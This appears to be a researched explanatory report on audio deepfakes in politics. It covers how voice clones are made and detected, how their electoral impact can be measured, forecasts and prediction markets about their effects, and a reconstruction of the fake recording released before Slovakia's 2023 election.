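# Predicted and measured political effects of audio deepfakes

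## What an audio deepfake is and how political impact can be measured

An audio deepfake is a recording in which software imitates a real person's voice saying something that person did not say. The software usually uses a voice clone, a synthetic version of the voice built from samples of the person's speech. Politicians' voices are easy to clone because broadcasters and parliaments publish hours of their speech. A clip that spread two days before Slovakia's September 2023 parliamentary election became a standard example in warnings that audio deepfakes could swing elections.

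Recordings can also mislead without AI, through impersonation, selective cutting, slowed playback or false captions. Researchers call such recordings cheapfakes. Listeners may react to a convincing cheapfake the same way they would to a deepfake, so some of the evidence on political effects applies to both. But judging what AI has added requires distinguishing the two.

### How software copies a voice

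Most cloning starts from typed text. A text-to-speech model trains on millions of hours of recordings from many speakers, and the user then supplies a script and a short sample of one person's voice. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system. A codec, a program that compresses sound, turns each second of audio into fifteen frames of ten codes each. The model predicts codes from the script, much as a chatbot's model predicts words, and a decoder turns the codes into sound. To clone a voice, the user gives the model either a clip of the person speaking or a speaker embedding, a list of 192 numbers that summarises the voice. The clip also carries over rhythm and recording conditions, but the embedding produced the closer match in the report's tests.

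Instant cloning doesn't alter the model, and the clone is ready almost at once. A slower method, fine-tuning, adjusts the model's parameters to fit one speaker. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning*, a guide from a company that sells both kinds, says that an instant clone made from calm narration may sound different when the script is strongly emotional, and that a fine-tuned voice handles emotion better. This limit probably matters for political fakes, because public recordings of politicians are mostly speeches and interviews, and forgers often want something angrier or more furtive.

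In voice conversion, a performer speaks the script and the software replaces the performer's voice with the target's while keeping the words, so a human can supply the acting. In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tried five conversion systems and five text-to-speech systems on recordings from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. The converted speech was less clear. A transcription program got 6% to 20% of its words wrong, depending on the system, compared with 3% to 4% for text-to-speech.

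A forger can also splice a few synthetic words into a genuine recording and leave the rest alone. Gris and colleagues blanked out short stretches of deputies' real speeches, used a model to fill each gap with new wording that matched the surrounding sound, and blended the joins over ten milliseconds. They used a language model to find the smallest change that would reverse or distort the meaning, such as replacing "approved" with "rejected" or 15% with 51%. The audio around the altered words, including the echo of the chamber, is authentic.

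### What cloning takes in 2026

Cloning a voice takes very little recorded speech and very little money. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes cloning from three seconds of audio, using models that anyone may download and use for free. ElevenLabs requires at least ten seconds for an instant clone and recommends one to two minutes. Its cheapest plan with this feature costs $1 for the first month and $6 a month after that. Fine-tuning requires 30 to 180 minutes of good audio, and the company allows it only for the customer's own voice.

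A forger does not need a large computer either. Clark and colleagues have released a downloadable model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. In the clinical study *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, doctors cloned the voices of patients facing tongue surgery from brief recordings, offline, on a single workstation.

Commercial services place some limits on voice cloning. ElevenLabs says it checks that the customer is present and speaking, but concedes that this cannot guarantee the uploaded voice is the customer's. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies took no basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning with their products. A forger who runs a downloaded model on their own machine faces no customer check.

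Voice clones are good enough to pass as real in many settings. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested clones of 220 speakers made with ElevenLabs' instant service. Listeners who did not know that some voices were synthetic judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. A separate group, asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated, recognised the clones about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had first removed breaths and noise from both sets, which took away some of the clues.

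In a harder test, described in *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) played three listeners a genuine recording from a meeting and a Qwen3-TTS clone saying the same words, and asked which was real. The listeners chose the clone in only 27% or 36% of rounds, depending on the cloning method, so they usually identified the fake. Voters can almost never make this comparison, because the politician never said the words.

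### What sets audio apart from video

Nicolas Müller, an engineer at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security, told the broadcaster DW that audio fakes are somewhat harder to recognise than video fakes because they offer fewer clues. A video also has a picture, which has to match the sound.

To measure how much seeing a speaker helps people detect fakes, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, showed 501 people 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. Participants judged 57% correctly from a transcript, 64% from silent video, 81% from audio and 86% from video with sound. Accuracy was only five points lower without the picture, so most of the useful information was in the voice. Listeners can rely on the voice only while the imitation is imperfect.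 In a later experiment with videos, participants spotted 83% of fakes voiced by an actor but 72% of those voiced by text-to-speech software built with 2023 methods. The speeches were also formal, the speakers were world-famous and the participants were looking for fakes, so a muffled call involving a provincial candidate would presumably be harder to judge.

The muffled call suits audio deepfakes best because nobody expects a secret recording to have a picture, a clean signal or an official source. The listeners in Baroudi and colleagues' test relied on missing background sounds, absent breathing and an unnaturally steady pace to identify fakes, and a bad line can hide all of these. A specialist quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, names background noise, music and people talking over each other as obstacles to checking a recording. The format also makes a politician's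 denial less convincing, since a politician caught on a real recording might deny it too.

Forgers have repeatedly presented fake audio as recordings of private conversations. The Slovak clip purported to be a private conversation between a party leader and a journalist, according to Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*. The journalist Karen Rebelo reported that a "leaked" phone call using the cloned voices of a member of parliament and a well-known YouTuber circulated days before Delhi voted in May 2024.

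Audio also spreads through channels that outsiders cannot easily monitor, such as automated phone calls and WhatsApp voice messages. Nieman Lab raised this risk alongside the lower cost of making audio. *A First Look at COVID-19 Messages on WhatsApp in Pakistan* (2020) cites an analysis of 20,000 audio messages from 330 public WhatsApp groups, in which messages containing misinformation spread further than the rest. That analysis covered false audio in general, and only in groups that researchers could join. Nobody has a comparable count for private chats, so even the first step in measuring political impact is difficult.

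### Five levels of impact

"Impact" can mean several things, and arguments about deepfakes often slide from one to another. Five levels keep them apart.

| Level | What happened | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | People saw or heard the clip | View counts, call records, surveys |
| Belief | They took it for a genuine recording | Listening tests, surveys |
| Attitude | They changed their view of a person, party or institution | Experiments, repeated surveys of the same people |
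| Behaviour | They voted differently or stayed at home, or an official made a different decision | Voting records, exit polls, official documents, testimony |
| Outcome | The election, policy or conflict turned out differently | Results compared with the winning margin |

A long list of fakes does not even show that many people encountered them. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), a study of synthetic images, found that most of the images reached only small audiences and came from accounts with little visibility. View counts are also an imperfect measure of reach, because they may include repeat plays and people who heard the clip in a news report exposing it.

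People who hear a clip also don't necessarily believe it. Laboratory figures on belief need careful interpretation, because asking people whether a voice is real prompts a suspicion they might not feel when a friend forwards a message. Listeners also doubt real speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller (2026) collected judgments from 1,768 listeners, who correctly identified 71% of fake clips but only 64% of genuine ones. Five years earlier, the figure for genuine clips was 73%. Such doubt could increase the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by falsely calling a genuine recording fake.

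People who believe a deepfake may not change their attitudes. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a recording as proof that Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, had orchestrated an attack on civilians. Sudanese fact-checkers later found that the recording was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that some people believed the recording but rejected the story told with it, reinterpreting the words to fit their politics. Others distrusted the post mainly because its message clashed with their views. Attitudes can therefore shape belief as well as the reverse, so a survey showing that people who believe a deepfake dislike the politician in it can't establish whether the belief or the dislike came first.

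A voter's attitude to a candidate is only one of the things that decide their vote, so a supporter may think less of a candidate and still vote for the party. Changed votes alter an outcome only if there are enough of them in the right places, so a few hundred in a close district can matter more than 50,000 in a landslide.

For official decisions, a fake heard by a single minister or general could matter more than one heard by a million voters. The relevant evidence is what the official knew, when they knew it, and what other reasons there were to act.

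### The counterfactual and a simple estimate

Saying that a clip changed an election means saying that the election would have gone differently if the clip had never circulated, which nobody can observe. A party's defeat after a fake targeted its leader doesn't show that the fake worked, because the party might have lost anyway.

A rough estimate at least forces the assumptions into the open:

**votes changed = people reached × share who believed × share of believers whose vote changed**

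In an imaginary country, three million people vote. A clip reaches one million of them, 30% of those believe it, and 2% of the believers vote differently as a result. That makes 1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 6,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total. If all 6,000 voters switch from the target's party to its main rival, the gap between the two parties shifts by 12,000 votes. If they stay at home instead, it shifts by 6,000.

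Errors in these estimates multiply. Suppose the clip reached between 300,000 and one million voters, that 10% to 40% of them believed it, and that it changed the votes of 0.5% to 5% of believers. None of these ranges seems unreasonable for a clip that spread through private messages. The low values give 150 changed votes and the high values give 20,000, more than a hundred times as many. The last factor is usually the least reliable, because estimating it requires knowing how the believers would otherwise have voted.

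The factors also depend on one another. People who already dislike a politician may be the most likely to believe a damaging clip, but few of them would have voted for that politician anyway. Multiplying a belief rate found among opponents by a persuasion rate found among undecided voters would therefore overstate the effect. The formula also leaves out some effects, such as those on voters who hear about the clip second-hand or who rally to the target out of sympathy. It is most useful for testing whether a claim is plausible, by calculating how large each factor would have to be to account for the winning margin.

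### What polls can miss

Comparing opinion polls from before and after the clip usually can't replace these guesses, because most plausible changes in the party's support are too small for polls to detect.

If a party stands at 20% in a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people, the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A second poll of the same size has about the same standard error, so the standard error of the difference between the two is √2 times larger, about 1.8 points. By the usual 95% standard, a change must exceed 1.96 times that, about 3.5 points, to be distinguished from chance.

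In the imaginary country, 3.5 points is 105,000 votes, so polls would not detect the clip that changed 6,000 votes, or even one that changed 60,000. Steady polls can therefore be evidence against a very large effect, but not against one big enough to decide a close race. Detecting a one-point shift would take around 12,300 people in each poll, even with perfect random samples. Real polls have other errors, because some people refuse to answer and pollsters can misjudge who will vote.

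A five-point jump would exceed the threshold, but a debate, a scandal or a rival's withdrawal in the same week could also have caused it. When a clip appears two days before the vote, there may be no later poll, leaving only the election result to compare with the last one. The difference between the two combines any effect of the clip with polling error and the choices of voters who decided late.

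## What forecasters expected, and how the dated forecasts resolved

A clip released too late for pollsters to measure its effect may also be released too late for anyone to disprove it. Two American legal scholars, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, raised this problem in an early warning, *Deepfakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018). Published in February 2018, it listed nine harms that realistic fakes might do to national security and democracy. Two involved sound alone. In one, a clip "reveals" a candidate's crimes on the eve of an election. In the other, American officials seem to admit privately to planning an outrage abroad, just in time to disrupt a diplomatic initiative.

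### The fake released just before a vote

Their longer law review article, Chesney and Citron's *Deep Fakes* (2019), explains why timing matters. Some decisions happen at a fixed time and are very hard to reverse afterwards. Chesney and Citron call such a moment a decisional chokepoint. To exploit one, a forger has to release the fake early enough for it to spread but late enough that the victim can't rebut it in time:

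**time the clip needs to spread < time left before the vote < time a debunk needs to reach voters**

When an audio deepfake is released on the morning of an election, there is almost no time to debunk it, but there is also little time for it to spread, and it can't change the votes of people who voted early.

Chesney and Citron based the idea on a real video. In 2016, just before the draft in which American football teams choose new players, someone released footage of a leading prospect, Laremy Tunsill, smoking marijuana. Teams picked other players, and Tunsill may have lost as much as $16 million. The comparison with elections is loose because a few cautious managers could cost Tunsill millions, whereas a forger usually has to sway thousands of voters who already have opinions about the candidate.

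Chesney and Citron also discussed the 2017 operation against Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, which they attributed to Russia. Hackers stole campaign documents, altered some and released a large number of them. The attack was easy to trace, Macron's staff had planted false documents to confuse the hackers, and the material was not very scandalous even after the alterations. The release left journalists time to point this out. Chesney and Citron argued that a convincing recording of Macron could have done more damage. It would have given the hackers more scandalous material, but the attack would still have been easy to trace, and the planted documents would still have raised suspicion.

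They expected fakes to spread well because people like to share negative and new information. They cited a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, in which false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than accurate ones. But another study in their footnotes suggests that reach is limited, because about 10% of the public did most of the fake-news reading during the 2016 US campaign.

Chesney and Citron concluded that as the tools spread beyond governments, well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". They gave no date, so a few years without such a case can't refute them. If a fake had a 1% chance of deciding any given national election, the chance of at least one such case in 100 elections would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, but the chance of none in the first 20 would be 82%. They also expected a larger number of fakes to cast doubt on an election's legitimacy without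 changing the result.

Chesney and Citron thought capable intelligence agencies would usually judge a suspect recording sensibly when it affected diplomacy. They worried more that a fake would enrage the public during a summit and make it politically too hard for a government to compromise. They also coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real recordings as fake, and predicted that it would grow as the public learned more about deepfakes.

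### Warnings before the 2024 elections

Journalists applied the election-eve scenario to particular votes. In *Experts say deepfakes could swing the 2020 election*, Benson imagined a deepfake video of the Democratic candidate going viral at 2 pm on the day before the election. In this scenario, news agencies exposed the video as fake only once people were voting, and Donald Trump won. Benson said this could happen but did not predict it, and nothing like it happened.

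The warnings intensified in 2023 as AI tools improved. Fortune ran headlines that year about Minnesota legislators passing a bill against political and sexual deepfakes, and about Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, calling for an immediate ban on AI in elections. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum named AI-driven misinformation, a category far broader than cloned voices, as one of the biggest short-term threats to the global economy, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet*.

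Julius van de Laar, a political consultant and former Obama campaign aide, told a London conference that AI "might just make the difference" in a few swing states (Hetzner, 2024, *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn*). He added that anyone could use ElevenLabs' products to make fake robocalls for free and with almost no effort. In 2020, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a combined 44,000 votes, and losing all three would have meant a tie in the electoral college.

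Even that small margin would have been hard for a single clip to erase. Each voter who switches sides closes the gap by two votes, so roughly 22,000 switchers in the right places would have been enough. If, as in the imaginary country, 30% of listeners believe the clip and 2% of believers switch their vote, the clip would have to reach about 3.7 million voters in those three states. If those 2% stayed home instead of switching, it would have to reach twice as many.

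The Daily Beast cites a global survey from May 2024 in which 72% of respondents said they worried daily about deepfakes fooling them. That worry presumably includes scams, so the figure does not measure how many people expected a fake to decide an election.

### Why the sceptics expected less

*Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018) reported that in June 2018 Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, wondered why nobody had yet used deepfakes to imitate politicians, since the tools existed and the motive seemed obvious. That December, Hwang wrote in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* that deepfakes had not appeared in the US midterms. Hwang bet that they would make no significant appearance in the 2020 elections either, and thought they might never pose a significant threat.

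Hwang expected detection software to improve as forgers made more fakes for it to learn from. Large platforms would then remove the fakes, leaving them on sites with few users. Another sceptic, Giles, thought deepfakes would no longer fool anyone because the public had heard so much about them. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford University that studies the internet and society, rejected these arguments in a published reply. It cited the serious harm that deepfakes were already doing to individuals, especially women, but this harm is not evidence about elections.

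Hwang's argument applies better to videos on public platforms than to voices, because a social media company can't take down a phone call and often can't inspect a private voice message. Experts also disagreed about detection. Chesney and Citron quoted Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, who thought software that could conclusively tell real from fake was decades away.

More researchers questioned the alarm in 2023. In Marketplace's *Should we worry about deepfakes and an "epistemic apocalypse"?*, Joshua Habgood-Coote doubted that the catastrophic predictions were justified. That October, in *Misinformation reloaded?*, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier addressed fears that generative AI would make false content more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. They argued that extra supply would matter little, because people already ignore most of the content available to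 them and a small minority consumes most misinformation. They also argued that forgers could already make convincing material with older tools, and often didn't need to, and that generative AI does little to help a personalised message reach the right person.

Forecasters disagreed about what had held forgers back. Chesney and Citron thought forgers mainly lacked the means, so cheaper tools would bring more attacks. Simon, Altay and Mercier thought audiences' limited attention and demand mattered more. The Daily Beast took a similar view, asking why intelligence agencies had not been hiring voice impersonators since sound recording was invented. This is a good argument about governments, which could always afford an impersonator, but a weaker one about a lone activist or a local rival, who can now clone a voice for a dollar.

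The historian Daniel Immerwahr argued in The New Yorker's *We've Been Wrong to Worry About Deepfakes (So Far)* that another reason for calm is that people seem to have good instincts for when someone is deceiving them. That may be true of videos with a familiar context, but it is harder to accept for isolated voices, since listeners in Barrington, Cooper and Farid's test recognised clones only about 60% of the time.

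By mid-2024 the sceptics had gained some support. Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who in late 2023 had criticised people for minimising the risks, now compared AI's effect on misinformation to a snowball's effect on the ocean. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that it had so far proved hard to fool large numbers of voters with deepfakes. He also complained that it had become too easy to cast doubt on the integrity of elections. This concern was close to that of Chesney and Citron, who had foreseen that warnings about fakes could weaken trust in real evidence.

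### Four claims that evidence can test

The warnings come down to four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

1. **Fakes will flood campaigns.** Testing this requires counts of fakes and estimates of how many voters encountered them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's data and Simon and Altay's 2025 review both bear on it.
2. **A late fake will decide an election.** The fake has to change more votes than the winning margin can absorb.
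3. **A fake will cause a diplomatic or security crisis.** Officials or crowds have to act because of the fake, and not for reasons they already had.
4. **Real recordings will lose their force as evidence.** People have to dismiss genuine recordings that they would once have accepted. In an experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), politicians who falsely called a real video a deepfake gained higher ratings for leadership.

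Some of these claims could be true even if others are false, since fakes could be common in campaigns without persuading anyone, and a crisis could occur in a year with very few fakes.

### The two-million-view bet

In 2018, Hwang arranged a bet on whether a deepfake video would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet that one would. The video had to receive more than two million views before anyone debunked it, according to a Wired report quoted by Political Wire. The "yes" side stood to win Manhattan cocktails and the "no" side tropical tiki drinks. With stakes this small, the bet is a poor guide to how probable either side thought the event was.

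Metaculus, a website where users estimate the probability of future events, ran a narrower version, asking whether a deepfake video about a national U.S. political candidate running in 2018 would get at least two million views. The 81 forecasters' final estimate was 20%, and the question resolved "no", meaning that no video had met its criteria.

This result and Hwang's account of the midterms both favour the sceptics. Neither strictly settles the bet, which covered campaigns in every country, although a fake with that many views would have been hard to miss. The bet and the question both concerned how widely a video spread, not whether it changed votes. A cloned voice spread through phone calls would not have counted, whatever its effect.

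### What Metaculus users expected in 2023 and 2024

Metaculus later ran several broader questions, two of which it opened on the same day in May 2023. *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) covered claims made before 2025 that a deepfake image, video or audio recording had caused the loss, in a G20 country. *Will a major attack on voting systems in a G20 country* (2023) covered attacks widely attributed to an AI before 2025. In June, Metaculus added *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023), which covered behavior aimed at influencing the 2024 US presidential election. Meta uses the quoted phrase for networks of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them.

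An earlier question, *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), was whether such an attempt would make the front page of a major news source. It had no political condition.

The site combines users' estimates into a community forecast. The table also gives an average forecast for the whole period, calculated from each question's published score.

| What had to happen | Forecasters | Average forecast of "yes" | Final forecast of "yes" | Result |
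|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Deepfake video of a US candidate gets 2 million views in 2018 | 81 | 23% | 20% | No |
| Damaging deepfake makes a front page in 2023 | 211 | 62% | 75% | Yes |
| Losing politician in a G20 country blames a deepfake | 187 | 65% | 1% | No |
| People widely blame AI for a major attack on G20 voting systems | 75 | 7% | 0.1% | No |
| Meta reports AI-driven manipulation aimed at the 2024 US election | 65 | 72% | 66% | No |

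Forecasters gave a low figure for attacks on voting systems, so they did not expect every alarming event. They correctly expected a damaging deepfake in 2023. But their forecasts were too high on two of the three political questions that ran until the end of 2024. On one of those two, they still put "yes" at 66% when forecasting closed.

### How a final forecast of 1% led to a poor score

The question about losing politicians shows why the final forecast can mislead. Metaculus gives each community forecast a baseline score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

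**score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)**

Here p is the probability that forecasters gave to the correct answer. A 50% forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in the right answer would score 100. A confident wrong forecast can score several hundred points below zero. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says the site averages the score over the whole period from the question's opening to its scheduled close. For this question, that period was 23 May 2023 to 31 December 2024.

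The community's score was −51.7, so:

log₂ p = (−51.7 ÷ 100) − 1 = −1.517

p = 2^−1.517 ≈ 0.35

The correct answer was "no", so the score is the same as if forecasters had given "no" a steady 35% and "yes" a steady 65% for the whole period. If they had held their final forecast of 1% for "yes" throughout, they would have scored about 99. They must have thought "yes" likely for much of the period and lowered their estimate later. A forecast of 1% in the last days of 2024 took little foresight, because the event had almost no time left to happen.

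The forecast's ordinary average can't have been higher than about 65% and may have been much lower, because the formula behind the 65% figure averages logarithms and so penalizes confident errors heavily. For example, a forecast that stood at 90% for half the period and 1% for the other half would have scored −232 and 99 in the two halves, for an average of −67. That is worse than the actual score, even though the ordinary average of 90% and 1% is only 45.5%.

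A score of −51.7 is still poor. The median baseline score on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions was 17 as of November 2023. But Metaculus warns that scores on individual questions are not very informative. Five questions are also too few to establish a general bias towards alarm.

Even a false accusation by one defeated politician could have resolved the question "yes", so high early forecasts did not necessarily mean that people expected deepfakes to change results. The "no" resolution means only that no qualifying accusation came to light. The fake recording in Slovakia appeared while the question was open, but Slovakia is not in the G20.

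The Meta question has a different weakness, because its answer depended on what Meta detected and chose to publish. A "no" could mean that there was no such operation, that Meta missed it, or that Meta described it in other terms.

### The Manifold markets

On Manifold, users trade play money on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as a probability. One market was titled "AI voice synthesis will be used to fabricate dirt on a political opponent in ...". It would resolve "yes" only if a party, or a news organisation aligned with it, used a fabricated recording to damage an opponent. A fake that ordinary users made and nobody took up would not count.

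The market had 17 traders and resolved "no". Traders discussed the robocall that imitated Biden before the New Hampshire primary, but one pointed out that it did not invent a scandal. Another proposed resolving to "no" by default when nobody could offer a qualifying example. The result is only weak evidence that there was no flood of fakes, because the rules excluded most of the ways a campaign could use a cloned voice. PolitiFact's review of the election gives the sceptics broader support, as it found that the robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it, and that AI did not drive two major false stories of the final weeks.

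Manifold's *Will there be a major deepfake scandal* covered the same presidential campaign but used different criteria. The fake had to be an apparent attempt to influence the election and reach at least 100,000 voters. It also had to be conclusively debunked, and mainstream media had to report that many people believed it anyway. During the campaign, 41 traders put the chance at 26%. One of them noted that the Biden robocall had reached an estimated 25,000 voters at most.

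A third market, Manifold's *Will a deepfake impersonating a White House official*, covered the claim about security crises. Traders bet on whether such a fake would lead to a military incident involving US troops by 7 October 2025. A "yes" required credible sources to confirm that the fake directly contributed to hostilities or a significant operational response. At one point before the market closed, 27 traders put the chance at 11%. It ended with 40 traders and resolved "no".

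When Biden phoned in to a Kamala Harris campaign event in July 2024, some people claimed that the call was a recording or AI-generated. Traders bet real money on whether definitive evidence for this would emerge by the end of the month. The market attracted $120,000 in trades, and late trades put the chance at 0.1%, according to Struct (2024), which tracks trading data. This price doesn't measure how many members of the public believed the accusation.

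### What a "no" can rule out

A forecast that resolves "no" is better evidence that an event didn't happen if people would have noticed the event. If US troops had responded to a fake order, there would probably be military records, witnesses and press reports, so the absence of a confirmed incident is reasonable evidence that none happened. That evidence is limited to one kind of fake, one country's troops and a limited period, and does not cover a forged call that spoils a negotiation or misleads another government.

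A fake that changed an election would be much easier to miss. Manifold's *Will there be evidence by the end of 2024* was a market on whether AI would significantly affect the outcome of any election that year. A yes required both credible reports that AI had altered the result and confirmation from election authorities or recognised independent observers. Nine traders put the chance at 21% before it closed.

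One trader objected that election authorities check whether officials count votes accurately and do not usually study why people voted as they did. The market's creator replied that Scandinavian researchers do study this. But even good studies rarely isolate the effect of one clip, because it is hard to estimate how people would have voted without it. The market could therefore resolve "no" even if a fake decided a close election.

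Rules that require a debunk also exclude the most successful forgeries, those that everyone continues to accept as real. Crootof's bet and the major-scandal market were both subject to such rules. This limitation is no reason to assume that many undetected forgeries exist.

Prices in small play-money markets can also stay wrong. Suppose a trader on the military market was certain of "no" when "yes" stood at 11%. Betting 89 units of play money on "no" would return 100 when the market resolved, a gain of about 12%, but the stake would be tied up until then. A trader with better uses for the money might not bother, and one enthusiast can move the price in a market of 27 people. The price could therefore be 11% even if most traders thought the event almost impossible.

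Deadlines also make a "no" resolution more likely when the evidence takes time to collect. A trader in the election-outcome market pointed out that credible studies can take months or a year, so research on a vote in late 2024 might not appear until 2025, after the market closed.

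## The fake recording before Slovakia's 2023 election

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording appeared in which the leader of Progressive Slovakia (PS) seemed to discuss rigging the vote. It closely resembled the election-eve fake that Chesney and Citron had imagined. PS came first in both exit polls but lost to Smer by five percentage points in the official count. Journalists soon asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung.

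The PS leader, Michal Šimečka, was pro-Western and favoured supporting Ukraine. Robert Fico, the former prime minister who led Smer, promised to end military aid. The recording also imitated Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N known for reporting on corruption around Fico.

### The beer-price clip and other earlier fakes

Voice clones had already appeared in the campaign. About a week before the vote, the outlet Kulturblog released a fake in which President Zuzana Čaputová endorsed a candidate of the far-right party Republika, according to the AI Incident Database's *Deepfake Recordings Allegedly Influence Slovakian Election*. Republika then published two videos with cloned voices of Čaputová and Šimečka. The videos included a statement that the voices were fictitious, but it appeared only 15 seconds into a 20-second video, Wired's *Slovakia’s Election Deepfakes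 Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* (2023) reported.

On 26 September another clip circulated, in which Šimečka's cloned voice announced a plan to raise beer prices by 70% to 100%. Meta alerted Demagog, a Slovak fact-checking group that reviews Facebook posts for the company. Demagog's staff had never checked an AI-generated post. They traced the clip to an anonymous Instagram account, phoned experts and ran a speech classifier made by ElevenLabs. After a few hours they concluded that someone had altered the recording. Facebook added a warning label but left the clip online.

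### Hour by hour on 28 September

The recording of Šimečka and Tódová was a video lasting two minutes and 13 seconds, showing a still photograph of each. The sound was poor, so the forger added subtitles. The fake Šimečka talks about securing votes from Roma settlements and promises Tódová a payment that nobody could prove was a bribe.

Most of the times below come from a reconstruction by IPI, a press-freedom organisation, and the German newspaper taz.

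| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 10:43 | A Russian state news agency carries a claim by the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service that the US is interfering in the election to help PS |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posts the video on Telegram |
| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
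| About 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová a link |
| 15:45 | The news agency AFP, which also checks facts for Meta, starts examining it |
| 15:58 | Denník N posts a short statement calling the video a hoax |
| About 16:00 | The video spreads on TikTok and through mailing lists |
| 16:41 | Police warn of manipulated recordings connected with the election |
| 21:51 | AFP publishes its analysis |
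| 22:47 | Denník N publishes a longer statement |

Harabin's post is the video's first known public appearance. He forwarded the video from a private account called "Gabika Ha", and no earlier source is known. In *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, Kőváry Sólymos (2023) found that Harabin had been forwarding posts from this account since 2021. Harabin told her he did not remember sharing anything of the kind. Months later his spokesman told taz that posting the video had been a private decision.

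Marček told his followers he had no doubt that the recording was real. When Kőváry Sólymos asked where he had found it, he said he received about 300 messages and posted what he liked.

Sources disagree on when the Russian statement was published. IPI's reconstruction puts it at 10:43 in one place and 9:43 in another, and Kőváry Sólymos gives 11:43. The agency most likely published it at 11:43 Moscow time, which was 10:43 in Bratislava. If so, the statement can't have been a reaction to Harabin's post, which came more than an hour later. Daniel Milo, who ran the Interior Ministry's centre against hybrid threats, saw similarities between the statement and the recording but said he could not prove a connection.

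Denník N issued its denial less than four hours after Harabin's post and within an hour of Marček's. Šimečka called the recording a "colossal, evident piece of nonsense" on X, as translated in ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023). AFP published the first known debunk, as opposed to a denial, nine hours and 46 minutes after the Telegram post. It found anomalies in the recording and described the voices as unnatural, but acknowledged that no tool could identify AI-generated content with certainty. Its fact-checker, Robert Barca, had consulted outside experts and listed passages where the intonation sounded wrong. A data analyst interviewed by Kőváry Sólymos could not determine exactly how the forger had made the video.

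The fake recording came out early enough for AFP to publish a debunk on Thursday evening, before Saturday's vote, but many voters may never have seen the debunk.

### The election silence and the platforms

Slovakia requires campaigning to stop 48 hours before election day, as election observers from ODIHR, a European human rights and democracy office, noted before the vote. The restrictions also cover the media, and according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), they prevented journalists and officials from publishing specific statements about the recording. The police therefore warned of fake videos and recordings in general, without naming Šimečka.

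The silence was incomplete, since Denník N and AFP both said publicly that this video was false. It mainly made the video harder to debunk widely, because television and radio could not discuss the story freely. It presumably also kept the recording off mainstream news programmes, where many more people would have heard it. So it is hard to say whether PS would have been better off without the silence.

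Slovakia's media regulator asked Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok to block or label the video. According to The Dial, TikTok acted first, in the early afternoon, and Meta followed by late evening. The time given for TikTok is hard to reconcile with IPI's finding that the video spread there at about 16:00.

Meta told Wired that it had labelled both the beer-price clip and the vote-rigging recording and shown them to fewer people. Meta's ban on manipulated media covered only video in which someone appeared to say words they had never said, so a fake voice over a photograph did not violate the ban. In November Marček's post was still on Facebook with its label, and the recording was still on Telegram.

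### The search for whoever made it

Tódová filed a criminal complaint for defamation and damage to her rights, according to IPI's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*. In January 2024 a prosecutor refused to open an investigation and, by Tódová's account, said there was no recognisable offence.

Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023) was later updated to report that a prosecutor was investigating and that Tódová had testified on 6 March 2024. The recording's maker was still unknown. Milo was working on the hypothesis that Russia was responsible, and told The Dial that a Russian operative would have done it this way. He was judging by motive and method, and nobody has published technical evidence linking the file to Russia.

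### How many people heard it

The lower of the two common estimates comes from Barca at AFP, who told Kőváry Sólymos that the video had more than 100,000 views on Facebook and another 30,000 from one viral Instagram post. Marček's two Facebook posts accounted for about 50,000 of the Facebook views. The Dial reported Barca's view counts as numbers of people.

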